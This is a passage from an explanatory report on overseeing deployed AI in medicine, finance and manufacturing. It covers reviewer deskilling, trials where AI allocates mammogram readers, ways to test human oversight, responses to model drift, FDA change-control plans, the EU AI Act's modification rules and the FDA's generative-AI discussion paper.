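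If the change was due to lost skill, doctors working without AI were missing adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 than before. The endoscopists were experienced, and the decline appeared within months. But the study wasn't randomised, and changes in the patients or the workload might account for some of the difference. The result is a reason for other hospitals to check for a similar decline, but they can't use it to predict the rate of decline among their own doctors.

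Doctors' loss of skill can stay hidden while the AI works well, because their results with it may look as good as ever. The loss becomes dangerous when the model drifts or someone switches it off. The hospital then needs its doctors' independent judgement, which may be weaker than it was when the hospital bought the system.

Fully automatic reporting could also weaken radiologists' skills. If AI reported all normal chest X-rays, radiologists would see mostly abnormal ones, and Nash and colleagues warn that this could shift their sense of what is normal. Trainees would also get less practice at declaring an image normal, which some consider harder than spotting disease. The team suggests giving radiologists some normal images at random and having trainees read others as second reporters. The blinded audit described earlier could provide part of this practice without requiring extra readings.

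### Trials in which AI allocates readers

If review is most useful in cases where errors are common, a hospital should move its reviewers to those cases. Breast-screening programmes have tested this on a large scale.

In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists depending on its cancer risk, and marked suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as usual. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women randomly assigned to the two groups. Interval cancers, diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, are the best available sign of what a programme missed.

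| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is within the 20% increase that the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate, but the result doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%.

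A Spanish trial went further and left low-risk mammograms unread. It compared both strategies on the same 31,301 women, according to the Institut national du cancer. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read about a third of the examinations. Detection rose by 15% and recalls by nearly as much, so the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same.

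Since November 2021, Denmark's capital region has used AI software to decide whether one or two readers review each mammogram (RSNA, *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*). *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection there rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Unlike the randomized MASAI trial, this comparison used results from routine care with and without AI, so other changes could have contributed.

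These results are stronger evidence for allocating people well than for having them check everything. They come from screening programmes with specialist readers, national quality standards and years of follow-up, which few other users of AI have. They also don't show what happens under drift. If a new mammography machine made the software rate some cancers as low risk, those images would go to a single reader or to nobody, so the new errors would get the least human review.

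### The Purolea warning letter

The FDA's April 2026 warning letter, mentioned earlier, went to a small maker of homeopathic products in Livonia, Michigan. The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) describes an October 2025 inspection that found insects and filth in the factory. The company had released products without testing them for microbes, and its quality unit hadn't made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The products included unapproved treatments for shingles and genital herpes.

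The company didn't review the documents that AI agents had written for it. It also hadn't done process validation, which means showing before sale that a manufacturing process reliably makes an acceptable product. When investigators raised this, the company said it didn't know validation was required because its AI agent "never told" it.

The FDA called this overreliance. The human review it required for any future production would address errors in the documents but might not have revealed the missing validation. A reviewer can read every document an AI agent produces, find each one correct, and never notice that a required one is missing. To notice, the reviewer must know the rules independently of the AI. The FDA also advised the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation, which comes closer to supplying that knowledge.

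AI was only one part of a much larger failure. A company that doesn't test its products for microbes would have been dangerous even if people had written its documents, so the letter is poor evidence of how AI affects a well-run factory. It does show that the FDA won't excuse a violation because an AI agent didn't flag it.

### Should the law require human oversight?

Supporters of mandates such as Article 14 of the AI Act argue that testing can't remove every error and that someone must be able to stop the remaining ones. A named overseer also gives patients and borrowers a person to appeal to. Many people want a human involved. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported its use without a human.

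Ben Green made the best-known case against mandatory human oversight in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). Kandikatla and Radeljić quote his claim that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions". Green argues that oversight policies therefore "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" without fixing the algorithms. For example, if a public agency buys a flawed system for deciding benefit claims, requiring an official to approve each decision makes the purchase look safe. When the system wrongly refuses someone, the agency can blame the official.

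Green proposes shifting the main responsibility from individual overseers to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency adopted the algorithm.

Green's claim about people is arguably too general. Reviewers fail under some conditions and do well under others, as the physicians with traffic-light ratings and the radiologists in MASAI show. But the organisation has to create good conditions, and a legal mandate for oversight doesn't ensure that it will.

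Green's proposal would let an agency rely on individual review once the agency has proved that the review works. This responds to another objection, that institutions can't replace individual overseers because an annual review of a credit model won't help an applicant who needs a mortgage this week.

The AI Act requires effective oversight, so its defenders can say that a powerless official wouldn't meet that requirement. But the Act sets no measure of effectiveness, and Gaube and colleagues, who support oversight, acknowledge that it can become merely symbolic.

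Green's objection is strongest when an organisation uses a reviewer to excuse a bad model. The best answer is to keep requiring human review, but to count the errors reviewers catch in the safety case only if the organisation has measured how many they catch. If the remaining risk is too high, the organisation has to improve the model or stop using it. The person affected still has a reviewer who can reverse the decision, and the organisation can no longer use the reviewer as a substitute for a sound system.

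### How to test oversight

Applying the review formula means measuring both the share of errors that reviewers catch and the share of correct answers that they change to wrong ones. Most available measures cover only part of this.

| Measure | What the organisation does | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Plants known mistakes among real outputs and counts how many reviewers catch | Planted mistakes may be easier than real ones, and reviewers who expect them may look harder |
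| Override rate | Counts how often reviewers change the output | Whether the changes were right |
| Reading time | Records how long reviewers spend on each case | Whether a fast reviewer is skilled or careless |
| Unaided test | Has reviewers judge cases with known answers and no AI | How much the AI's output sways them |
| Blinded second reading | Has another expert reread a random sample of reviewed cases | Rare errors, because a small sample contains few of them |

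The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, but also the easiest to misread. Each day, the radiologist in the earlier calculation overturns about 11.6 of the 860 clearances, or 1.3%, and finds three missed patients among them. A colleague who overturned the same number at random would have the same override rate but find only one missed patient every two weeks. A falling override rate is as ambiguous as the rising agreement with the AI in the FAMOS study.

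A hospital can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. The trials with language models did this, but they planted errors in half of the cases. Reviewers who see errors that often have more reason to stay alert than a radiologist who sees one in 172 images, so a hospital should plant only a few. Planting two a day among the 860 cleared images would raise the daily number of errors from five to seven, which radiologists would hardly notice. At the statistical error rates used earlier for detecting drift, the hospital would need about 38 planted errors, or 19 days' worth, to tell a catch rate of 60% from one of 40%. It would also need a reliable way to remove each planted error before a report reaches a doctor.

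If a hospital tested reviewers only on seeded errors, a radiologist who recalled every patient would get a perfect score. The hospital also needs to include outputs it knows are correct, and many more of these than seeded errors. If a reviewer overturned three of 300 correct clearances, the estimated rate of wrong overturns would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. The break-even rate in the X-ray example was 0.35%, which is within that interval, so the hospital still couldn't tell whether review was reducing the number of errors. It could narrow the interval by pooling results across reviewers, but a good average might then hide one reviewer who catches almost nothing.

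The randomised comparison suggested earlier for confidence scores can also measure how far the model's output sways radiologists. The hospital would hide the output on a random share of images until the radiologist has recorded an opinion. This would also give radiologists regular practice without AI and reveal any loss of skill before the hospital has to depend on that skill. Reading those images would take longer, and the hospital would need enough of them to include a useful number of the model's mistakes.

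These results apply only to the cases tested. If a reviewer caught 60% of errors on images from the old scanner, the hospital doesn't yet know the figure for the new one. It should repeat the test whenever it has reason to think the model's inputs have changed.

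## What should be done when monitoring finds a problem?

When monitoring raises an alarm, the organisation has to find out whether the model has got worse, protect people in the meantime, correct the cause and check that the correction worked. Switching the model off can leave more patients undiagnosed than the fault itself would if too few staff can take over the work. Retraining is often the most thorough correction, but it changes the product that a regulator approved, so US and EU law both limit how a provider may do it.

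### From alarm to closure

If the X-ray hospital's audit suggests that the model's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%, the hospital first has to confirm the alarm. If it runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every 14 days, it should expect about 1.3 false alarms a year. If the model deteriorates once every two years, about one alarm in four is real. Staff can quickly check whether the audit sample was random, whether a second reader agrees with the reference labels, and whether anything else changed at the time. A new scanner in the same fortnight makes a real fall much more likely. The hospital can then read 500 fresh images a day instead of 100, which should confirm or rule out the fall in about three days.

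To find the cause, the hospital can run a few hundred of last year's images through the model again. A frozen model should give the same scores as before, and if it doesn't, someone has changed the software. If the scores match, the hospital can compare results by scanner, site and type of patient. Suppose the audit found 35 true cases from each of two scanners, and the model caught 32 from the old one but only 24 from the new one. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time.

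The harm includes patients the model has already missed. After 14 days at 80% sensitivity, it has missed about 140 people, 70 more than it would have at its earlier sensitivity. Rereading every image it cleared in that time would take about 12,000 readings. The hospital could instead rerun the model on the stored images with a lower alert threshold. On the figures worked out below, this would flag 1,400 more images and find 70 of the missed patients, or one for every 20 readings. In its guidance on planned updates, the FDA similarly asks manufacturers whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on an updated model and tell patients about clinically meaningful differences.

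The hospital next contains and corrects the problem, then retests. If sensitivity has returned to 90%, the hospital needs about 83 true cases to show that it is above 80%, using the same error rates as before. At 500 readings a day, collecting them takes less than four days. The cases must be new. If the team chose a threshold because it worked well on the audit's 70 cases, retesting on those cases would make the correction look better than it is.

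Once the AI Act's high-risk duties start, Article 26 will also require the hospital, as a deployer, to report the problem and suspend use if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It will have to inform both the provider and the supervising authority.

Finally, the company updates its risk file with the cause, the evidence, the correction and the remaining risk. ISO published its machine-learning guidance for devices, ISO/TS 24971-2, in June 2026. According to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), where monitoring matters to safety, manufacturers should now define retraining triggers, rollback criteria and the frequency of drift monitoring in the risk management plan. They should also track versions of the device, the model, the training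 data and the test data. A company that does this will have made many of the difficult decisions before an alarm. But NSF adds that the guidance mentions drift-detection thresholds without developing them, so the company must decide how to set them itself.

### Dividing the work between provider and deployer

The hospital and the company usually need each other's information to complete the investigation. The hospital has the images, the radiologists' reports and the results of later scans, while the company has the training data, the earlier versions of the model and any reports from other customers.

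| Step | Hospital | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Reads fresh images without seeing the model's output | Asks other customers whether they see the same fall |
| Find the cause | Lists local changes in equipment, software and patients | Compares the new images with the training data |
| Judge the harm | Finds and recalls missed patients | Works out which other sites are at risk |
| Contain | Adds readers, or restricts or suspends use | Warns customers and supplies settings it has tested |
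| Correct | Repairs its own data feed or equipment | Repairs, retrains or replaces the model |
| Close | Retests on local cases | Reviews the evidence and updates the risk file |

If five hospitals with the same new scanner report a drop in performance, the scanner is the likely cause. If only one of them does, the company should look for a local fault. A single hospital can't make this comparison, and the company can make it only if its customers send it their results.

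*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) points out that a supplier further up the chain can retrain a model and change its clinical behaviour without the deployer doing anything. It treats the division of monitoring and change control among the parties as a governance question in its own right, and recommends contracts that require suppliers to provide documentation. A hospital's contract could also settle which images it may share and how quickly the company must respond. If the two sides began negotiating data-protection terms only after the alarm and took two weeks, the model would miss another 70 patients beyond those it would have missed at its old rate.

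### Choosing a treatment

The right treatment depends mainly on the cause, and every treatment can create a new risk.

| Treatment | When it fits | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the data feed | Inputs arrive late, incomplete or in the wrong format | The repair disturbs other systems that use the same feed |
| Move the decision threshold | The model still ranks cases well but catches too few | More false alerts, which readers may start to dismiss |
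| Recalibrate | The ranking is sound but the stated probabilities are wrong | A correction based on few labels, or one that suits only the average patient |
| Defer more cases | Errors are concentrated among cases the model marks as doubtful | Longer queues, while confident errors still get through |
| Restrict use | Errors are concentrated in one scanner, site or patient group | Excluded patients wait longer, or staff ignore the restriction |
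| Roll back | A recent update caused the problem | Old faults return, and the old version may not suit current data |
| Retrain | The relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, and good labels exist | New kinds of error, or worse results on older kinds of case |
| Suspend | The harm is serious and staff can do the work unaided | A backlog, and mistakes by overloaded staff |
| Withdraw | No correction makes the risk acceptable | Patients permanently lose any benefit the model gave them |

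The banking agencies' remedies of adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding a model all appear here in some form. Recalibration is the easiest to misuse. It can make scores of 80% right 80% of the time again, but if the new scanner causes the model to score diseased lungs like healthy ones, recalibration won't separate the two.

Under ISO 14971's order of preference, the company should first try to retrain the model to read the new scanner's images correctly, which makes the design itself safer. A software rule that rejects those images or sends them to a radiologist is a protective measure and comes second. An email asking radiologists to be careful with the new scanner is only information and comes last.

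In an emergency, however, the opposite order is usually faster. The company can send the email the same day, but it may need weeks to release the software rule and months to collect images, retrain and test. It makes sense to do all three as each becomes possible. The email is a reasonable first step, but the company shouldn't close the case just because it has sent it while a safer design is still practicable.

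### A lower threshold, rollback or suspension?

With the new scanner, the X-ray model catches 40 of the 50 daily findings and raises 135 alerts, 95 of them false. If a lower threshold restores sensitivity to 90% but reduces specificity to 80%, the model catches 45 findings and raises 190 false alerts. Misses fall from 10 to 5, and total alerts rise from 135 to 235.

The table compares this with the alternatives. It assumes that radiologists take two minutes per image, recognise every true alert, and find 90% of cases without the model. For the restricted option, it also assumes that the new scanner produces half the images and that the model's sensitivity is 70% on those and 90% on the rest.

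| Option | Images to read each day | Hours of reading | Findings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 135 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Lower the threshold | 235 | 7.8 | 5 |
| Return to the old scanner | 140 | 4.7 | 5 |
| Use the model only on the old scanner | 570 | 19 | 5 |
| Suspend the model | 1,000 | 33 | 5 |

The lower threshold prevents five misses a day but requires 100 extra readings, or 20 for each miss prevented. This is well below the 100 that the hospital was willing to accept in the deferral example. But only 19% of alerts are now correct, down from 30%. If readers become sceptical and dismiss more than one in nine of the true alerts, they will find fewer than 40 patients a day, and the hospital will be worse off than if it had done nothing. The five misses that remain each day also exceed the limit of four that the hospital set in the first example, so the lower threshold would reduce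 the problem but not resolve it.

Rolling back the model wouldn't address the cause, because nobody changed the model. An earlier version has probably never processed images from the new scanner and could do worse. The hospital could go back to the old scanner, if it still has it, or try to restore the old image settings. Rolling back the model would make sense if sensitivity had fallen just after a software update, since the previous version would then have a record on the same scanners and similar patients.

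Suspending the model would require more than four radiologists working eight-hour days. They would need to find more than 80% of cases unaided for suspension to result in fewer misses than doing nothing, and more than 90% for it to result in fewer misses than using the lower threshold. Their unaided performance may also have declined while they relied on the model.

If only one radiologist is available, 240 patients get a reading that day and 760 wait, about 38 of them with the finding. If the radiologist read the images in random order, suspending the model would increase the number of findings detected that day only if the model's sensitivity had fallen below about 22%. This comparison is crude because hospitals would read urgent cases first and reach the others eventually, but it shows why a hospital should plan for suspension in advance. The plan should name the people or outside service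 that will read the images, set the order in which they take patients, and include practice sessions without the model. Otherwise, the hospital could have to choose between breaching its duty to suspend under Article 26 and leaving most of its images unread.

### Setting action thresholds

A hospital can set its action thresholds by working backwards from the harm it will tolerate:

extra missed cases = extra misses a day × (days to detect + days to respond)

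If the hospital misses five extra patients a day, and takes 14 days to detect the fall and seven to respond, it will miss 105 extra patients. If it will accept no more than 50 in one episode, it has ten days to detect the fall and respond. With a 14-day audit, it can't meet that limit however quickly it responds. If it reads 500 images a day after the scanner arrives, it can detect the fall in about three days, which leaves a week to respond.

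It also has to decide whether to act before it has confirmed an alarm. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real. Lowering the threshold costs 100 extra readings a day and prevents five misses a day if the fall is real. If the hospital would accept 100 readings to prevent one miss, it should act when

p × 5 × 100 > 100

or when p is above 20%. About one alarm in four was real in the earlier calculation, so the hospital should lower the threshold as soon as the alarm sounds and restore it if the fresh readings show nothing wrong. With a new scanner in the building, the case for acting is stronger still.

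The same rule leads to a different decision about suspension, which requires 865 extra readings a day and also prevents five misses. That is 173 extra readings for each miss prevented, so the hospital wouldn't suspend the model on this basis even if it were certain that the fall was real. It would need another reason, such as a legal duty, evidence that sensitivity was still falling, or a cause that nobody could identify.

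These sums are a reason to set a warning level that triggers extra readings and a separate action level that triggers containment. Both levels should depend on how long a fault has lasted as well as its size, because a small fall that goes unnoticed can do more total damage than a large one.

### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, a device manufacturer generally needs a new FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that wants to retrain its model for each new scanner could therefore have to apply repeatedly. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA authorise a plan for such changes in advance. The manufacturer can then make the changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

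The current guidance on these plans is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final but non-binding. It replaced an edition from December 2024. The FDA Group, a consultancy, reports that the update removed references to Biden-era AI policy. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the company expects from it.
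- The modification protocol explains how the company will make and test each change.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

The protocol has four components. For the X-ray company, data management would cover how it collects and labels images from a new scanner and keeps test images separate from training images. Retraining practices would cover which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining. The FDA gives observed data drift as one possible trigger. For performance evaluation, the company would set the tests and pass marks in advance. Update procedures would cover how hospitals receive the new version, what the company tells them about it, and how the company monitors it afterwards.

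The FDA recommends that the manufacturer compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Suppose the X-ray company accepted a loss of up to two percentage points in sensitivity and compared each version only with the one before. Five updates could then each pass while sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%.

The protocol should also state that if a change fails its test and the company can't resolve the failure, the company will record the result and not release the change. The company may test again only if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. Without this restriction, it could keep testing until a bad version passed by chance. A bad version with a 5% chance of passing each independent test has about a 40% chance of passing at least one test in ten.

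The FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with hypothetical devices. One analyses photographs of skin lesions, and its plan lets the manufacturer add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification without a new application. The manufacturer would need a new application to add a thermal camera or a version for patients to use themselves. In another example, the plan allows the manufacturer to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings. If the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, however, it needs a new application.

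The guidance is non-binding, but a manufacturer must follow its authorised plan. According to the FDA, deviating from it would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency could respond with seizure or an injunction.

A plan is therefore most useful for foreseeable drift, such as new scanners. It would have helped less with COVID-19, because a manufacturer can't specify tests for a disease nobody has seen. A plan may also omit emergency measures. The FDA asks whether the manufacturer will have criteria for rolling back an update, but only as one of many example questions. If the X-ray company's authorised product has a fixed threshold and its plan doesn't mention changing it, the company may need a new application before it can lower the threshold. The company would do better to include a tested range of thresholds from the start.

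### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The EU AI Act uses the idea of a "substantial modification" for a similar purpose. Springlex's *Article 96 Guidelines from the Commission on the implementation of this Regulation* reproduces most of the definition. A change made after release is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements. An unplanned change to the system's intended purpose also counts.

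A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment under Article 43 after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, the same article exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the initial assessment. The X-ray company could therefore use much of the same planning in both markets, although FDA authorisation of a plan has no legal effect in the EU.

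The rule can also change who is responsible. As Khan and Saeed explain, a downstream organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations under Article 25. If the hospital lowers the threshold within a range that the company tested and described in its instructions, the change is a planned one and the hospital remains a deployer. If it retrains the model on its own images without the company's involvement, it may well become the provider and take on duties that few hospitals could meet.

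As worded, the definition covers changes to the system, so it probably doesn't cover a frozen model whose performance falls because a hospital bought a new scanner. Unplanned retraining that restored sensitivity from 80% to 90% could then require a new conformity assessment, while leaving the model at 80% would not. The provider would still have to address the fall under its monitoring and accuracy duties, but it would have a reason to delay retraining, the best correction. Planning for retraining in the initial assessment removes most of the incentive to delay.

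The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among the Commission's planned guidance, along with separate guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain. The guidelines on substantial modification will be most useful if they specify how large an unplanned change in performance must be before it affects compliance.

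### Concept improvement, retraining and continuous learning

According to NSF, ISO/TS 24971-2 treats concept improvement, retraining and continuous learning as separate options after release, with different consequences for risk management. ISO calls the stage at which developers choose the model type, training algorithm and acceptance criteria "concept development", so concept improvement presumably means revisiting those choices.

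| | What changes | In the X-ray example | When people can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept improvement | The design, such as the type of model or its inputs | The model also uses the patient's previous X-ray | Before release, as for a largely new product |
| Retraining | The parameters, at a planned time | The company adds 5,000 images from the new scanner | Before each release |
| Continuous learning | The parameters, automatically during use | The model adjusts after each confirmed diagnosis | Before the first release, then only by monitoring or automatic checks |

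A hospital may need to know whether a supplier's "update" means retraining the model or developing a better concept. Retraining on new images might correct errors on a new scanner, but it can't resolve X-rays that are ambiguous in themselves. For those, the supplier needs a better concept.

The FDA will consider plans with automatic updates, but it describes them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what the software may change. It also distinguishes global updates, which are the same for every customer, from local ones. If 200 hospitals each have a model that learns from their own patients, the company soon has 200 different models to monitor, and it can learn little about one hospital's model from another's results.

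### Should a model stay locked?

The main argument for a locked model is that people can learn what to expect from it. The model in use is still the one that was tested for approval, results from different hospitals can be combined, and radiologists can learn its usual mistakes. Frequent updates also make monitoring harder. With 100 audit readings a day, the X-ray hospital needs about 50 days to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%. If the company released a new version every month, the hospital would never collect enough cases on one version to detect it.

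The argument for updates is that a locked model can still get worse. The four hospital systems in Kopanitsa's study and most of the models Vela's team tested got worse over time. But nobody retrained the models in either study, so the results show the possible harm of doing nothing and don't show whether updating would have helped.

Epic's second sepsis model is more direct evidence for updating. It was trained on each hospital's own records and scored higher overall than the original on the same patients. But Epic had also redesigned the model, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from newer or local data. The Toronto researchers who linked drift to changes in blood testing also updated their mortality model when their detector signalled drift, and reported that this improved its performance during the pandemic.

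Newer data don't always produce a better model. When researchers in Hong Kong tested intensive-care models on patients from 2018, the one trained on data from 2013 did best. A hospital that had retrained every year on the latest year's data would have replaced it with a worse model, though the differences were small and may be due to chance. One possible reason is that a single year contains fewer cases than several years combined, so discarding older data can hurt a model more than the newer data help it.

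Retraining can do much more damage when the labels come from the model's own output, as in the earlier example of a hospital that files every cleared image as "finding absent". At 80% sensitivity, the files mark only 40 of the 50 true cases as positive. If the next version catches 90% of those 40 and none of the others, it finds 36. At the same rate, the version after that finds about 32. True sensitivity has fallen from 80% to about 65% in two updates, while each new version scores 90% against the hospital's files. A real model would probably catch some of the mislabelled cases, so the decline would be slower, but a company that tested only against those files wouldn't see it.

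Continuous learning is most exposed to this problem because nobody checks the labels before the model uses them. It is easier to justify where correct labels arrive quickly and independently of the model, as in a factory that physically tests every batch. For most hospital and credit models, it is better to keep each version locked while it is in use and retrain when monitoring or a known change gives a reason. The provider can then test every new version on blinded labels before release.

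The company can reduce the number of images radiologists must read for that test by running the new version silently beside the old one. If both process the same 1,000 images a day and disagree on 40, radiologists need to read only those 40 to learn which version catches more findings and which raises more false alerts. The images on which they agree don't affect this comparison, but the hospital still needs its random audit because both versions may be missing findings in the same patients.

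## Do these controls work for generative models and agents?

The controls described so far work only partly for generative models, which write text or produce other new content, and for agents, which use software tools to carry out a series of steps. Most of the controls suit models that give each case a score or a label. Running a fixed set of test cases every night can catch a vendor's changes faster than an audit of patients could. But measures of uncertainty are harder to apply to free text than to labels, human review gets harder as outputs get longer, and regulators have so far given firms little help with either problem.

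### What the rules leave out

Three of the documents compared earlier exclude generative AI, with different consequences. ISO/TS 24971-2 is the companion guidance to ISO 14971, so a manufacturer whose device uses a large language model has to apply ISO 14971 without it. SR 26-2 gives banks no specific guidance on generative or agentic models, but the Federal Reserve still expects banks to determine suitable controls through their own governance practices. The draft Annex 22 from PIC/S and the European Commission would bar generative models from critical manufacturing uses. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties, by contrast, apply whatever kind of model a system contains.

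The Federal Reserve's stated reason for caution is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". This is reasonable, since its previous guidance stayed in force for 15 years and detailed advice on today's language models would become outdated much sooner. Medicines regulators have a more technical problem. A factory can try to describe the "input sample space" in Annex 22 when the inputs are camera images of vials, but can hardly do so when they are free-text reports. A generative model can also produce different outputs from the same input, so a model that passes a test once may not pass it again.

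The main objection is that firms use the technology anyway. Aldridge and Krawciw report that 88% of the finance professionals they surveyed had no working governance framework for agentic AI, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a self-selected LinkedIn poll. Their count of regulatory filings is stronger evidence. Of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI, only 24 reported a formal governance policy.

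Hybrid systems create another difficulty. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read applicants' payslips and passes the income figure to a conventional credit model. SR 26-2 covers the credit model but not the payslip reader. If an update makes the reader count overtime as regular pay, the credit model will approve loans it should refuse, and validators may find nothing wrong with the credit model. But the guidance tells banks to consider data quality and dependencies among models, so the sensible interpretation is that the bank should validate the payslip reader as part of the credit model.

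Medical devices can also combine generative and deterministic parts. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products cleared, describes an UpDoc device that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Its outer layer is a language model that holds the conversation, and its inner layer is a deterministic protocol. Fixed rules make such a design easier to test, but they can't correct a bad input. If a patient said "fifteen" and a language model recorded "fifty", the rules would be applied correctly to the wrong number.

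### The EMA workshop

The ban in Annex 22 may not last. Respondents to the 2025 consultation supported allowing generative AI in medicines manufacturing, and EMA is now reassessing its position. At its workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, it asked experts from industry, universities and regulators which guardrails and risk-based limits could make this use acceptable.

EMA said it expected the workshop to produce a report of contributions and recommendations, which would not itself change the text. In November the annex was still a consultation draft, so manufacturers had no final ban or permission to plan around.

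A partial ban would be easier to defend than a total one. A factory could let a language model copy batch numbers from scanned records if ordinary software then checked each number against a database, but there is no comparable way to check whether a model's summary of a contamination incident left out the important part.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The US regulator, FDA, gives a much fuller account of the problem in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026. The paper has no legal force. It isn't draft or final guidance, proposes no change in policy, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses.

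The paper assesses risk on two axes. The first is the activity, which ranges from giving non-directive information, to directing the user's action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting autonomously. The second is the consequence of relying on a wrong output. Four of the examples Innolitics gives from the paper show how the axes combine.

| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
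|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts autonomously | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower the risk. According to the law firm WSGR, the risk of the same output may depend on whether the user is a patient or a professional, or a generalist or a specialist. A conversation can also start as information and end as instructions, and Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) stresses the agency's interest in realistic exchanges that do this.

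The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to evidence before release, which borrows from how medicine trains and licenses doctors. A company would first run its device through benchmarks, meaning reusable tests and datasets. Innolitics lists ten elements, which include all three risks. The tests would cover whether answers stay consistent across repeated runs and rewordings, whether the device gives overconfident answers on contested or outdated information, and whether an agent stops for human approval before an irreversible action. Refusing too often would also count as a failure.

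The company would then confirm the results under realistic conditions. Options include testing on past patients' data, running the device silently alongside normal care, using actors as patients, having clinicians judge real cases, and running prospective studies. WSGR notes that the company would test the finished device, because prompts, retrieved documents and the user interface all affect performance. For some uses, the FDA might assess the clinician and the device as a team.

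After release, the company could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after any change to the model, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and monitor for drift against thresholds set beforehand. The paper asks whether such monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before release.

Many of these devices will rely on a foundation model from another company. The device maker may know little about how that model was trained, and Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that this makes errors hard to attribute. The FDA suggests a voluntary master file, in which the model's developer would confidentially give the agency details such as training data, known failures in healthcare and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file without seeing it, so it would help the FDA's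 reviewers more than it would help a device maker trying to diagnose a fault. The paper acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

### How people responded

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports more than 500 comments with widely varied advice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes to plan evidence, but not as a new system for classifying devices. The Chamber wants objective criteria and worked examples because two companies could otherwise place similar products differently, and it warns that companies would be tempted to design around sharp boundaries. It also objects to the word "competency" and prefers tests of specific tasks that don't imply general, human-like ability. This objection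 has merit, because a device that passes a broad medical exam could still be bad at the one task a hospital bought it for.

Opinions differ most on whether to accept less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which would benefit commercially from an easier route to market, calls this a rare change that saves companies money and gives the FDA more evidence. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, replies in effect that the idea isn't new. Existing FDA guidance allows later data to settle some questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept the trade. She also finds no discussion of how a company should define the requirements that determine its pass marks. For example, a company whose model drafts X-ray reports would need to decide what makes a report acceptable before testing the model.

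To see the harm this trade could do in the X-ray example, suppose a company releases a model after a small test suggests 90% sensitivity, when the true figure is 80%. In the earlier audit example, one hospital missed about 70 extra patients before discovering a gap of that size. If 20 hospitals pool their audits, they find the gap in less than a day instead of 14 days, but they still miss about 70 extra patients in total because they are using the model on 20 times as many people. Auditing a larger share of images is the only way to reduce that number. The trade is therefore reasonable if the company audits heavily at first and releases the product gradually, but much less so if "monitoring" means waiting for complaints.

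Formal policy may take a while. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices appeared in 2019, and the key guidance followed years later. In the meantime, companies learned from individual decisions what the agency would accept.

### Drift that a vendor causes

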